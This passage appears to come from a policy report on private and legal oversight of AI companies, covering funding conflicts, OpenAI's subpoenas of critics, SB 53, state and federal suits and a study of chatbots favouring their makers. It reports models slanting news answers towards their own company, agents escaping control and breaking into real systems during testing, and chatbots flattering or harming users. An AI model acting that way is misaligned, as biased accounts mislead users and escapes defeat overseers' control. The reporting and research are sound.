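| Access | Decides who may examine its models, records and staff | None |
| Hiring | Employs its overseers, or might do so later | Revolving door |
| Legal pressure | Sues critics or demands their documents | Retaliation |
| Control of information | Influences what the public hears about it | Publicity campaigns; playing down harms; ethics washing |

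Access probably has no entry because a regulator can often demand documents by law, whereas a private assessor has to ask for them.

Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports and draft the list. The team then labelled 100 news articles by hand, with two people reading each one. It drew 25 at random from the experts' own collection and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act. The team recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms and found none in 11 articles. Disregard for existing laws was among the most common mechanisms.

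The list is more useful for recognizing tactics than for measuring how common they are. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' own collection but only 3% of those from Reuters, so the choice of articles greatly affected the totals. The two readers at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, though they later settled their differences. Some categories are also very broad. "Playing victim", for example, covers companies' complaints about unfair rules, which are sometimes justified. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the tactics changed any regulation.

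### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation is now the largest American charity by estimated assets. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and share rights, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times. That year it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations.

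Its giving has since grown quickly. JRJ's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same filing, reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the past eight months and has paid out hundreds of millions. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. In October the Foundation gave $50 million to 163 local nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The same month, the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities use AI in public services.

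These sums are large for the recipients but small for the Foundation. Its 2025 grants came to about 0.025% of its year-end assets, and even $1 billion is only 0.6%. Most large American foundations must pay out about 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of this size. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains that this rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is legally a public charity. Some delay is reasonable, because shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. But the lack of a minimum gives the Foundation more influence, since nonprofits know that it could give far more and doesn't have to.

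The worry is that groups that might criticise OpenAI now want its money. Two of the three programmes the OpenAI Foundation lists, on civil society and AI resilience, fund the kinds of organisations and researchers that might otherwise examine the company. The October grants also support local journalism. A charity director who hopes to apply next year may decide not to sign a critical open letter this year, even if nobody at OpenAI would have held it against them.

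The best-documented case so far is more reassuring. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations formed to challenge OpenAI's restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation gave PICO a $450,000 grant. PICO's director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant placed no limits on its advocacy beyond those in charity law, and that it would stay active in the coalition.

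PICO also said it would keep urging the Foundation to give more. This is a legitimate demand, but it puts the coalition in an awkward position, because some of the groups that watch over OpenAI's charitable assets would benefit if the Foundation spent them faster. A nonprofit might sincerely come to see larger grants as the main issue and put less effort into the question of who controls the company.

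OpenAI's advisory commission shows how a company can influence those who watch it. In 2025 OpenAI asked the commission, a group of nonprofit leaders that included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, how it should use its charitable wealth. The commission recommended a $50 million fund for communities, more transparency, and a clearer separation between the charity and the business. OpenAI created the fund, but almost all the charity's directors still sit on the business's board. The commission disbanded after delivering its report, so it could not press for its other recommendations.

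Money from AI also reaches investigators who take no money from the companies. Redwood Research, one of the two groups that OpenAI invited to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations.

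This dependence is weaker than dependence on a direct grant from a company. Donors who made their money at Anthropic may be happy to fund criticism of OpenAI, and some would fund criticism of Anthropic too. But they would all have less to give if AI shares collapsed. A researcher who relies on them can safely expose one company's faults, but may find it harder to argue for a long industry-wide pause.

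### Company money in universities

Many AI researchers at universities also take money from technology companies, so universities may not be a safer base for critics. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Birhane and colleagues review other ties, including company-funded doctorates and academics who draw a company salary while publishing under their university's name. Companies also sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms.

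These figures measure how common the ties are, but not whether they change what researchers find. The best evidence on that comes from medicine. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were about a third more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the product, and ordinary measures of study quality did not explain the difference.

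Manufacturers can get this result without corrupting anyone, by sponsoring studies of their most promising products, comparing those products with weak alternatives, or choosing researchers who already agree with them. An AI company could similarly pay for honest research on how chatbots help students and none on how its managers respond to warnings. Academics also depend on companies for computing power and access to models, so even a professor with a government grant may avoid questions that can't be answered without a company's data.

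### Access and job offers

An assessor who fears losing access may soften a report even if no one makes a threat. Suppose an assessor finds ambiguous signs that a model hid its reasoning. The report could defensibly call the evidence "troubling" or "inconclusive". If "troubling" carries even a small risk that the company will not invite the assessor back, the assessor has a reason to choose "inconclusive".

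An assessor may soften its findings to keep its access to a company, and its motive may be public-spirited. If it expects next year's model to be more dangerous, it can reasonably think that the public gains from having someone inside the company when that model arrives. But the same argument will apply next year, so the assessor may never publish the strongest version of any finding.

Nobody has measured how strongly AI companies influence their assessors, though METR's harsh review of Anthropic suggests that the influence is not always strong. Finance provides some evidence that companies reward friendly outsiders. Until 2000, American companies could brief selected stock analysts in private. Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto (2006) found that analysts who issued favourable recommendations went on to improve their forecasts more than less favourable analysts did, which suggests that managers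 were giving them better information. The pattern disappeared after a new rule stopped companies from disclosing important information selectively.

Hiring raises a similar problem, because few people know how to evaluate advanced models and AI companies pay them very well. In a small example from the 2025 transparency index, the researchers disclosed that one of them joined Google, a company the index scores, in October 2025, after the scores were final. People usually start discussing a job before they take it, but nothing suggests that this affected Google's score. Readers can check, because the index publishes its scoring indicator by indicator.

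Studies of other overseers disagree about whether future job prospects make them more lenient. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) found that credit analysts who later went to work for companies they rated gave those companies better ratings than other agencies did, but did not inflate the ratings of other companies. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that government lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcing financial rules, perhaps because toughness showed their skill.

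The hope of being hired by an AI company could make assessors more thorough or more discreet, depending on what they guess the company wants. A company that wants to find its models' flaws will hire the person who found the most, but one that wants a reassuring report will prefer someone discreet.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. A party to an American lawsuit can demand evidence from people outside the case.

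Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a watchdog that helped produce "The OpenAI Files". *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that on August 19 his roommate messaged him that a man was at their door with legal documents. OpenAI wanted his organisation's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, wrote in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* that a sheriff's deputy served him as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin said OpenAI had asked for all his private communications about SB 53, the California AI safety law that Encode was then supporting.

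OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said the company wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that having a sheriff serve papers was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on aligning it with other standards.

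Kwon's explanation is reasonable when it comes to Musk's money. If a competitor had secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI, the court and the public would have had good reason to want to know. The request for messages about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because the lawsuit concerned OpenAI's charitable promises, not California's safety rules.

The recipients called the subpoenas intimidation. The San Francisco Foundation received one after leading a petition that asked California's attorney general to block the restructuring. Johnston said insurers had refused to insure The Midas Project because of news reports about its subpoena. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, he suggests that making an organisation uninsurable may be another way to restrict its speech. He also denied being close to Musk, pointing out that his group had criticised Musk's management of xAI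 even more harshly than it had criticised OpenAI.

Calvin wrote that he sent OpenAI a written objection instead of his messages and that the company did not reply. The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Encode and The Midas Project kept criticising OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed Musk's case in May 2026. The dismissal removed OpenAI's stated reason for the subpoenas. OpenAI has published no evidence that Musk directed either group.

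The subpoenas therefore did not silence the critics who spoke about them. A subpoena is a routine expense for OpenAI but can take up weeks of work for a charity with one employee. The subpoenas' effect on other groups is impossible to measure, because a small group that read about Johnston's insurance and decided to work on something else would have had no reason to announce it.

### How chatbots discuss their makers

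Companies have long tried to influence what the public hears about them, and reporters often help by quoting them. Birhane and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of AI coverage in the New York Times, which found that 67% of the quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. AI companies can also influence the public in an unusual way, through their chatbots, which many people now ask to explain the news, including news about the companies themselves.

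In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether chatbots play down their makers' controversies. They chose 21 models from seven companies and collected 206 negative news stories about those companies. They asked the models about the stories in 25 ways, for example whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 for language, content and completeness.

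The researchers adjusted the scores statistically for the story, the question, the model that answered and the model that scored the answer. Some scandals are worse than others and some models are more positive about everything, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. They then measured how much more favourable a company's models were towards their own maker than these factors predicted. They had registered the method publicly before running the test, which made it harder to keep trying analyses until one produced a striking result.

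On this scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means that a company's models are always as favourable as possible about their maker and as unfavourable as possible about everyone else.

| Company | Favouritism towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
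| Alibaba | 0.004 | -0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | -0.003 | -0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | -0.011 | -0.025 to 0.002 |

The study found strong evidence of favouritism for the first four companies and none for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The effect is about 0.6 points on the five-point scale for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI. A user would never notice the smaller effect in a single conversation, but it could matter across millions.

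Some individual answers were much more slanted. The researchers gave Grok 4.3, an xAI model, a post about how Grok had consulted Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza, and asked how they should change their behaviour towards xAI. Grok 4.3 recommended no change and treated xAI's response as a point in the company's favour. The researchers had picked this answer as an extreme case.

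The study does not show that any company intended this. A company might deliberately train its models to protect its reputation, or it might do so accidentally by training them on text its employees wrote. A model might also develop the tendency without being trained to. Finke and Casper point out that Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude, asks the model to be even-handed on political questions but also to avoid causing the company reputational harm. That instruction concerns harm from Claude's own actions, but a model could apply it too broadly.

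For each of the four companies with a clear effect, the newest model was the least partial. This may be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. The results for Alibaba and DeepSeek are less certain to hold for other stories, because the researchers found few negative stories about either company.

This bias could affect overseers who use AI in their own work. A journalist who asks ChatGPT to summarise a dispute about OpenAI may get an account slightly more favourable to OpenAI than another company's model would give. Researchers who use models only to score texts face less risk, since the study found no favouritism when models judged answers and were not told which model had written them. Using models from at least two companies and checking any disagreement by hand is a sensible precaution.

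### Ways to reduce dependence

The simplest remedy is to refuse money from the companies, as Transluce does for its assessment of OpenAI. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, and other funders exist. The laboratory behind the list of 27 tactics, for instance, has grants from the MacArthur Foundation and several European funds. But refusing payment doesn't remove the influence companies have through access and future jobs, and it is easier for a well-known group with rich donors than for The Midas Project.

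An endowment offers more security. It is a sum that an organisation invests permanently, spending only part of the returns. California required something similar in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Their charitable assets went to new institutions, such as the California Endowment, whose boards were separate from the insurers. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's restructuring had abandoned this model.

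The OpenAI Foundation could still endow an independent watchdog without giving up control of the company. A $1 billion endowment with a 4% annual payout would provide $40 million a year, slightly more than Redwood's entire grant. OpenAI would have to give up any say over the watchdog's board, and the watchdog would have to sell any OpenAI shares it received. Otherwise a critical report could reduce the watchdog's income. The main risk is complacency, because nobody could cut off the watchdog's money if it did poor work.

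Pooled funding makes it harder for one company to punish an overseer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) describes a $15 million effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation to pay mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. A reviewer who embarrasses OpenAI would still have two other backers. But the contributions are voluntary, so a company could decline to renew its share. A levy on every large developer, based on revenue, would be more dependable, though somebody would need the power to collect it. Even a levy would not fully protect a critic of the whole industry, since every contributor might want to defund that critic.

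Researchers can also settle their publication rights before the work begins. In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to research on AI and children, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the research teams will control their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. Critics had dismissed an earlier $2 million OpenAI programme on AI's harms as "grantwashing". The new terms partly address this criticism, because the company cannot suppress a result it dislikes. But publication rights do not help if the company chooses which questions to fund, or if researchers avoid an awkward finding because they want another grant.

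Assessors who work inside companies reply, with good reason, that they need to accept some dependence to get access. METR had to accept terms that let Anthropic veto its review in order to see evidence the company had withheld from the public. A group that refused all such conditions would have stayed independent but learned nothing that other outsiders didn't already know.

The reply is convincing about access, because only the company can grant it. It is much less convincing about money, which others can provide, and about jobs, since nobody needs to work for a company to examine its model. An assessor can accept a company's security rules, decline its fees and bar its own staff from working there for two years after an assessment. It can also publish enough of its evidence for critics who have no access to lose to draw harsher conclusions than it did.

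## Whether private oversight works without law behind it

A levy on AI developers could pay for assessors without tying them to one company, but a government would have to collect it. Other private mechanisms also depend on law, though less obviously. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company because two attorneys general insisted on it, and employees who report dangers have little protection beyond what statutes give them. Writers on oversight disagree about how much this dependence matters, and some think outside groups should not direct companies at all.

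### Three views of private oversight

Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a March 2026 essay by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, calls for a "third way" between corporate self-regulation and state enforcement. Independent boards, watchdog groups, university laboratories and councils of users would act together as counterweights to companies and governments. Its reasons are that companies abandon their own rules when following them would put them at a competitive disadvantage, that governments overreach, and that Meta's board shows a body can stay independent of both.

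Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause supports the first premise well. For the second, the essay cites Gabon's suspension of Facebook and TikTok and the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Both are good reasons to have courts that restrain officials, but neither shows that a watchdog can do its job without officials. The third premise is the weakest, because Meta gave up nothing of value in the essay's example of a ruling it obeyed. The ruling concerned an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities that Meta had wrongly taken down.

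The proposed remedies also depend on government. The essay calls for an overseer that the company does not appoint, with binding powers and money from an industry-wide fund modeled on Universal Service Funds. US telephone companies pay into such a fund because federal law requires them to. A company could accept this kind of overseer voluntarily, but it could then presumably withdraw too.

Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made a more pragmatic case for private checks on discrimination by algorithms. Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, did not oppose regulation, but thought that legislators were too reluctant to act and that codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblowers would have to provide some of the oversight. That premise is weaker now that California has passed a law on the most capable models and officials in many states are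 investigating or suing OpenAI.

Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, arguing that civil society "cannot substitute for state accountability". They argue that AI's harms are too serious and too unevenly spread for self-regulation, and that the people most exposed often lack the information and money to demand anything from a company. Civil-society groups can make harms visible and represent those people, but only if they have funding and officials have to listen.

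The argument is persuasive, but the index supports it only indirectly, because it rates 135 governments and no companies. Its figures also give reason not to rely on governments, since a state that announces rules without applying them is no better than a company that does the same. The average score is about 35 out of 100. Where a government had an active policy framework on some aspect of AI, the researchers found evidence that it was carrying it out in only 55% of cases. Only 29 countries had an independent oversight body.

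The third view is that unelected groups have no mandate to direct a lawful business. The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic version in 1970, when he attacked executives who spent shareholders' money on social causes. He wrote that people who pressed companies to do this were seeking "by undemocratic procedures what they cannot attain by democratic procedures". On this view, campaigners who want AI companies to slow down should persuade voters and legislators, because nobody can vote out a charity's director or an outside assessor who judges badly.

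This objection is strong against a small body with a veto. Eleven directors of the OpenAI Foundation interpret the interests of "all of humanity", and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. The objection is much weaker against an employee who resigns or a newspaper that publishes a document, since neither directs the company. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic also knew who would choose the directors when they bought their stakes.

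Friedman's argument also assumes that the business is lawful and that the political process is a fair place to settle the matter. He accepted that companies must compete "without deception or fraud", and California now accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety. AI companies and their executives also spend heavily on politics, so a campaigner who follows Friedman's advice will have to contend with them there too. Still, his objection addresses a question that the other two positions tend to skip, which is where an overseer that can stop a company should get its authority. A statute is a better source than the overseer's own good intentions.

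### The duty to follow a published framework

California's SB 53 makes voluntary safety frameworks legally binding by requiring large developers to follow the ones they publish. The duty applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They have 30 days to publish a material change to their framework and the reasons for it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with it.

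Under the law, an outside watchdog that catches a company ignoring its own framework can now report a possible offence to the attorney general, who can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the framework.

SB 53's fine alone would not deter the company in the earlier hypothetical, which stood to gain $300 million by releasing a model early. Even if exposure and punishment were certain, a single violation would cost it only $1 million. If SB 53 does deter companies, it is because an official finding of lawbreaking would also alarm customers and investors and help other people's lawsuits.

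Within weeks, in February 2026, The Midas Project made the first accusation. The small watchdog, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, alleged that the company had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" and that the dispute might become the law's first test. OpenAI read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combined strong hacking abilities with a capacity for long independent work, while the watchdog read it as requiring them for strong hacking abilities alone. The attorney general is not known to have brought a case over the allegation.

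A legal duty to keep promises may lead companies to make fewer of them, because the more precisely a company states its commitments in a framework, the easier it is to prove a violation. OpenAI published a governance framework in May 2026 that is separate from its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it classifies how dangerous its models are. With two documents, a company can argue that the law covers only one of them and keep its more ambitious promises in the other, where breaking them is not automatically an offence. OpenAI may have wanted a single text for legal compliance, but the arrangement shows how a company could reduce its legal risk without withdrawing any promises.

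Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training, which fits the same worry. The company blamed competition, and nothing public shows that the law influenced the decision, but the pledge would have been uncomfortable to keep in a legally binding document.

This worry is a reason to write the law differently while keeping promises enforceable. SB 53 requires companies' frameworks to cover certain subjects, such as how they define dangerous capabilities and use outside assessors, but mostly lets companies decide how strict to be. If a legislature set minimum thresholds, companies would have less they could withdraw. Companies also gain less from splitting promises between documents because, under other laws, they can be liable for misleading the public wherever they made the statement.

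### California's suit and the federal inquiry

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is using one of those laws. In August 2026 he opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and on September 29 he served a subpoena, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state stop conduct that endangers the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure, closely monitored conditions while it ignored its own internal policies.

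California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The second remedy is unusual among the mechanisms used against AI companies because it reduces G, the gain from going ahead. A company that expects to lose the profit has less reason to take the risk, even if the additional penalty is small.

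OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to the technical reports and safeguards OpenAI has published since July. The first point is fair, since Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems, but it is a better argument for suing more companies than for dropping this case.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which no private overseer had learned. But the state's access is far from complete. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The agreement that let OpenAI restructure already gave him a right to quarterly meetings with senior staff, and evidently that had not been enough either. Unlike an assessor, he can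 ask a judge to compel the company to produce the rest.

His position is awkward because the defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose charitable assets he has a duty to protect. Penalties against the Foundation would come out of money meant for the public, so a court order changing how the company tests its models would serve the charity's beneficiaries better than a large fine.

Other officials have also demanded information from AI companies. A coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June about matters including its treatment of minors and its models' tendency to flatter users (Goddard, 2026, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*). Fifteen states demanded answers about the break-in (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection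 law nationally, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation had begun in the summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*), and by mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (Washenko, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry also covers METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Investigators may only want information from METR. Even so, companies may show less to an assessor whose notes the government can demand, and a nonprofit has far less money for lawyers than OpenAI does. Congress could reduce the problem by protecting assessors' confidential working papers while requiring the companies to hand over the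 underlying records.

None of these cases has produced a ruling that changed a company's conduct. OpenAI paused training and added controls before California sued, and it had several reasons to do so. The cases do show that public and private oversight support each other. California's complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI, and other states rely on whistleblowers and the company's published admissions.

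### Who may take a company to court

A legal duty has little effect if the people it protects cannot enforce it, and the rules differ greatly from one duty to another.

| Duty | Who can sue |
|---|---|
| A charity must serve its stated purpose | The attorney general, and in some cases the charity's directors or someone the attorney general authorises |
| A public benefit corporation must balance profit against its public benefit | Stockholders with large enough holdings |
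| A large AI developer must follow its safety framework (SB 53) | California's attorney general |
| A business must not deceive the public (California) | Public prosecutors, and people who lost money or property |
| A product must not be dangerously defective | People it injured, or their families |
| Competitors must not agree to restrain trade | Governments, and people whose business or property suffered |

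The right-hand column does not list the public as a whole. Someone who fears that an AI company will cause a disaster must either wait until the company injures them or persuade an official to act.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California got OpenAI to change its restructuring plan in 2025 without going to court. Delaware's attorney general examined whether the new company's profit motive would dilute the charity's mission and whether the nonprofit was being treated fairly, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. A coalition of charities could have made the same requests, but OpenAI could not safely complete the restructuring while two officials with the right to sue were ready to challenge it.

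*Musk v. Altman* was the only attempt by a private person to have a court decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, asked the court to award $150 billion to the charity and reverse the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of his company, xAI.

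After three weeks of testimony in May 2026, nine jurors took two hours to find that Elon Musk had missed the three-year limit for suing OpenAI (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (Associated Press, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the verdict rested on a question of fact.

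The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had made a binding promise or broken one. OpenAI won, but it cannot claim that a judge approved its conversion. The trial also put directors and executives under oath, and their testimony is the best public evidence of how OpenAI's safety committee works. Few other private plaintiffs could have paid for such a case, and oversight cannot depend on a co-founder being rich and angry enough to sue.

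California's attorney general generally has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so the state could still raise the question that Musk raised too late. Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring, so he is unlikely to challenge it as a whole, but he could more easily enforce its terms. State law also lets an attorney general authorise a private party to bring some charity cases, so well-informed groups such as Not For Private Gain could go to court if Bonta or a successor allowed it.

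### Families' suits over chatbots

People injured by a product can sue without an official's permission, and dozens have sued OpenAI. Judge Ethan Schulman is handling 33 coordinated cases in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Many plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged a relative's delusions or suicidal thoughts. Civil-society lawyers do much of the legal work. Tech Justice Law (2026), a nonprofit legal group, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

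The main legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family has to prove that a defective design caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would require families to prove negligence, and that is usually harder. The families reply that OpenAI chose to make the chatbot emotionally intimate and that this choice was the defect. If Schulman agrees that ChatGPT is a product, L rises for every company that sells a chatbot, including those not yet sued.

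State governments have brought similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did so on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight complaints share long passages and mainly accuse the company of claiming that a harmful product was safe. Iowa added a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. All eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023 (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

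The Meta cases suggest how much such suits can cost a company. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts Meta's settlement over children's safety at $18 billion, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI* reports that the same legal approach won $942 million. These figures may not cover the same claims, but even the lower figure is more than 900 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

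OpenAI changed its product while these cases were pending. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week later and introduced them at the end of September. Bonta said that month he was "encouraged" by the company's response to the suit and to other reports of harm, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In August 2026, two months after Florida's suit and the states' subpoena, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards.

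This is moderately good evidence of constraint, but OpenAI had probably been working on some of the features already, and the FTC, legislators and reporters were pressing it at the same time. The features also rely heavily on the user's family. Habib's father said the family had never worried about ChatGPT, and parents who are not worried are unlikely to switch on controls.

Character.AI, a smaller company whose users talk to invented characters, made a larger concession. In October 2025, after several families had sued it, the company announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which were its main product. The change meant losing users, so the company probably would not have made it without outside pressure, though some of that pressure came from officials. It agreed to settle several of the suits in January 2026.

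Lawsuits of this kind work only after somebody has suffered a harm that a court can trace to the company. A family suing over a teenager's conversations with a chatbot can show the judge a record of them, but nobody could show a court comparable evidence of harm from a model that might escape its developer's control next year. A catastrophe could also ruin the company before it paid most of its victims. Liability therefore constrains chatbots for teenagers better than it constrains the dangers that most worry the companies' own staff.

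### A slowdown as an antitrust problem

The law can also punish companies for restraint. In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies supported slowing development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that safety measures needed time to catch up, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). On September 18, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' statements amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors to hold back their products.

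Every serious plan for a coordinated pause would need an agreement between companies, and American antitrust law forbids anticompetitive agreements. Executives who express the same opinion in public have not necessarily agreed to anything, but a company that says it will slow down if its rivals do is close to proposing an agreement. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so a cautious lawyer may advise executives not to discuss a pause with competitors at all.

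A good motive would not necessarily protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected that defence. Such strictness makes sense because companies that are allowed to meet to agree on safety may also agree to delay it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case by promising not to do so.

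Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Sam Altman said that work on safety did not have to wait for one. Altman is right about exchanging test methods or warning each other of an attack, which carry little legal risk. Amodei's caution seems better founded for an agreement to stop training. A law that ordered all the companies to stop under the same conditions would remove that legal risk, since they would be obeying the government rather than acting on an agreement with each other.

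Currently, a subscriber can sue over a slowdown that they believe makes a chatbot worse, but fear of the next model does not give a citizen grounds to sue.

### Chemical plants, garment factories and nuclear reactors

Older industries offer evidence on how far private rules work with different amounts of law behind them.

| Programme | Penalty for breaking the rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|
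| Responsible Care, US chemical industry, from 1989 | Almost none at first | Members' emissions fell more slowly than other companies' |
| Bangladesh Accord, garment industry, from 2013 | Arbitration for brands, loss of orders for factories | Factories fixed about 85% of the listed hazards in five years |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, US, from 1979 | Pressure from peers and insurers, with a regulator in the background | Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell from about seven a year to fewer than one |

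The chemical industry created Responsible Care after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members of the American trade association had to adopt codes on pollution prevention and other matters, but the association did not expel companies that failed to follow them. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the programme's effect using government records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants and 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than companies outside the programme.

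Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied a longer period, ending in 2001, and allowed for companies with certain traits choosing to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar non-member plants. One explanation is that members benefited from the programme's reputation without doing the work it required, and perhaps used that reputation to resist stricter regulation.

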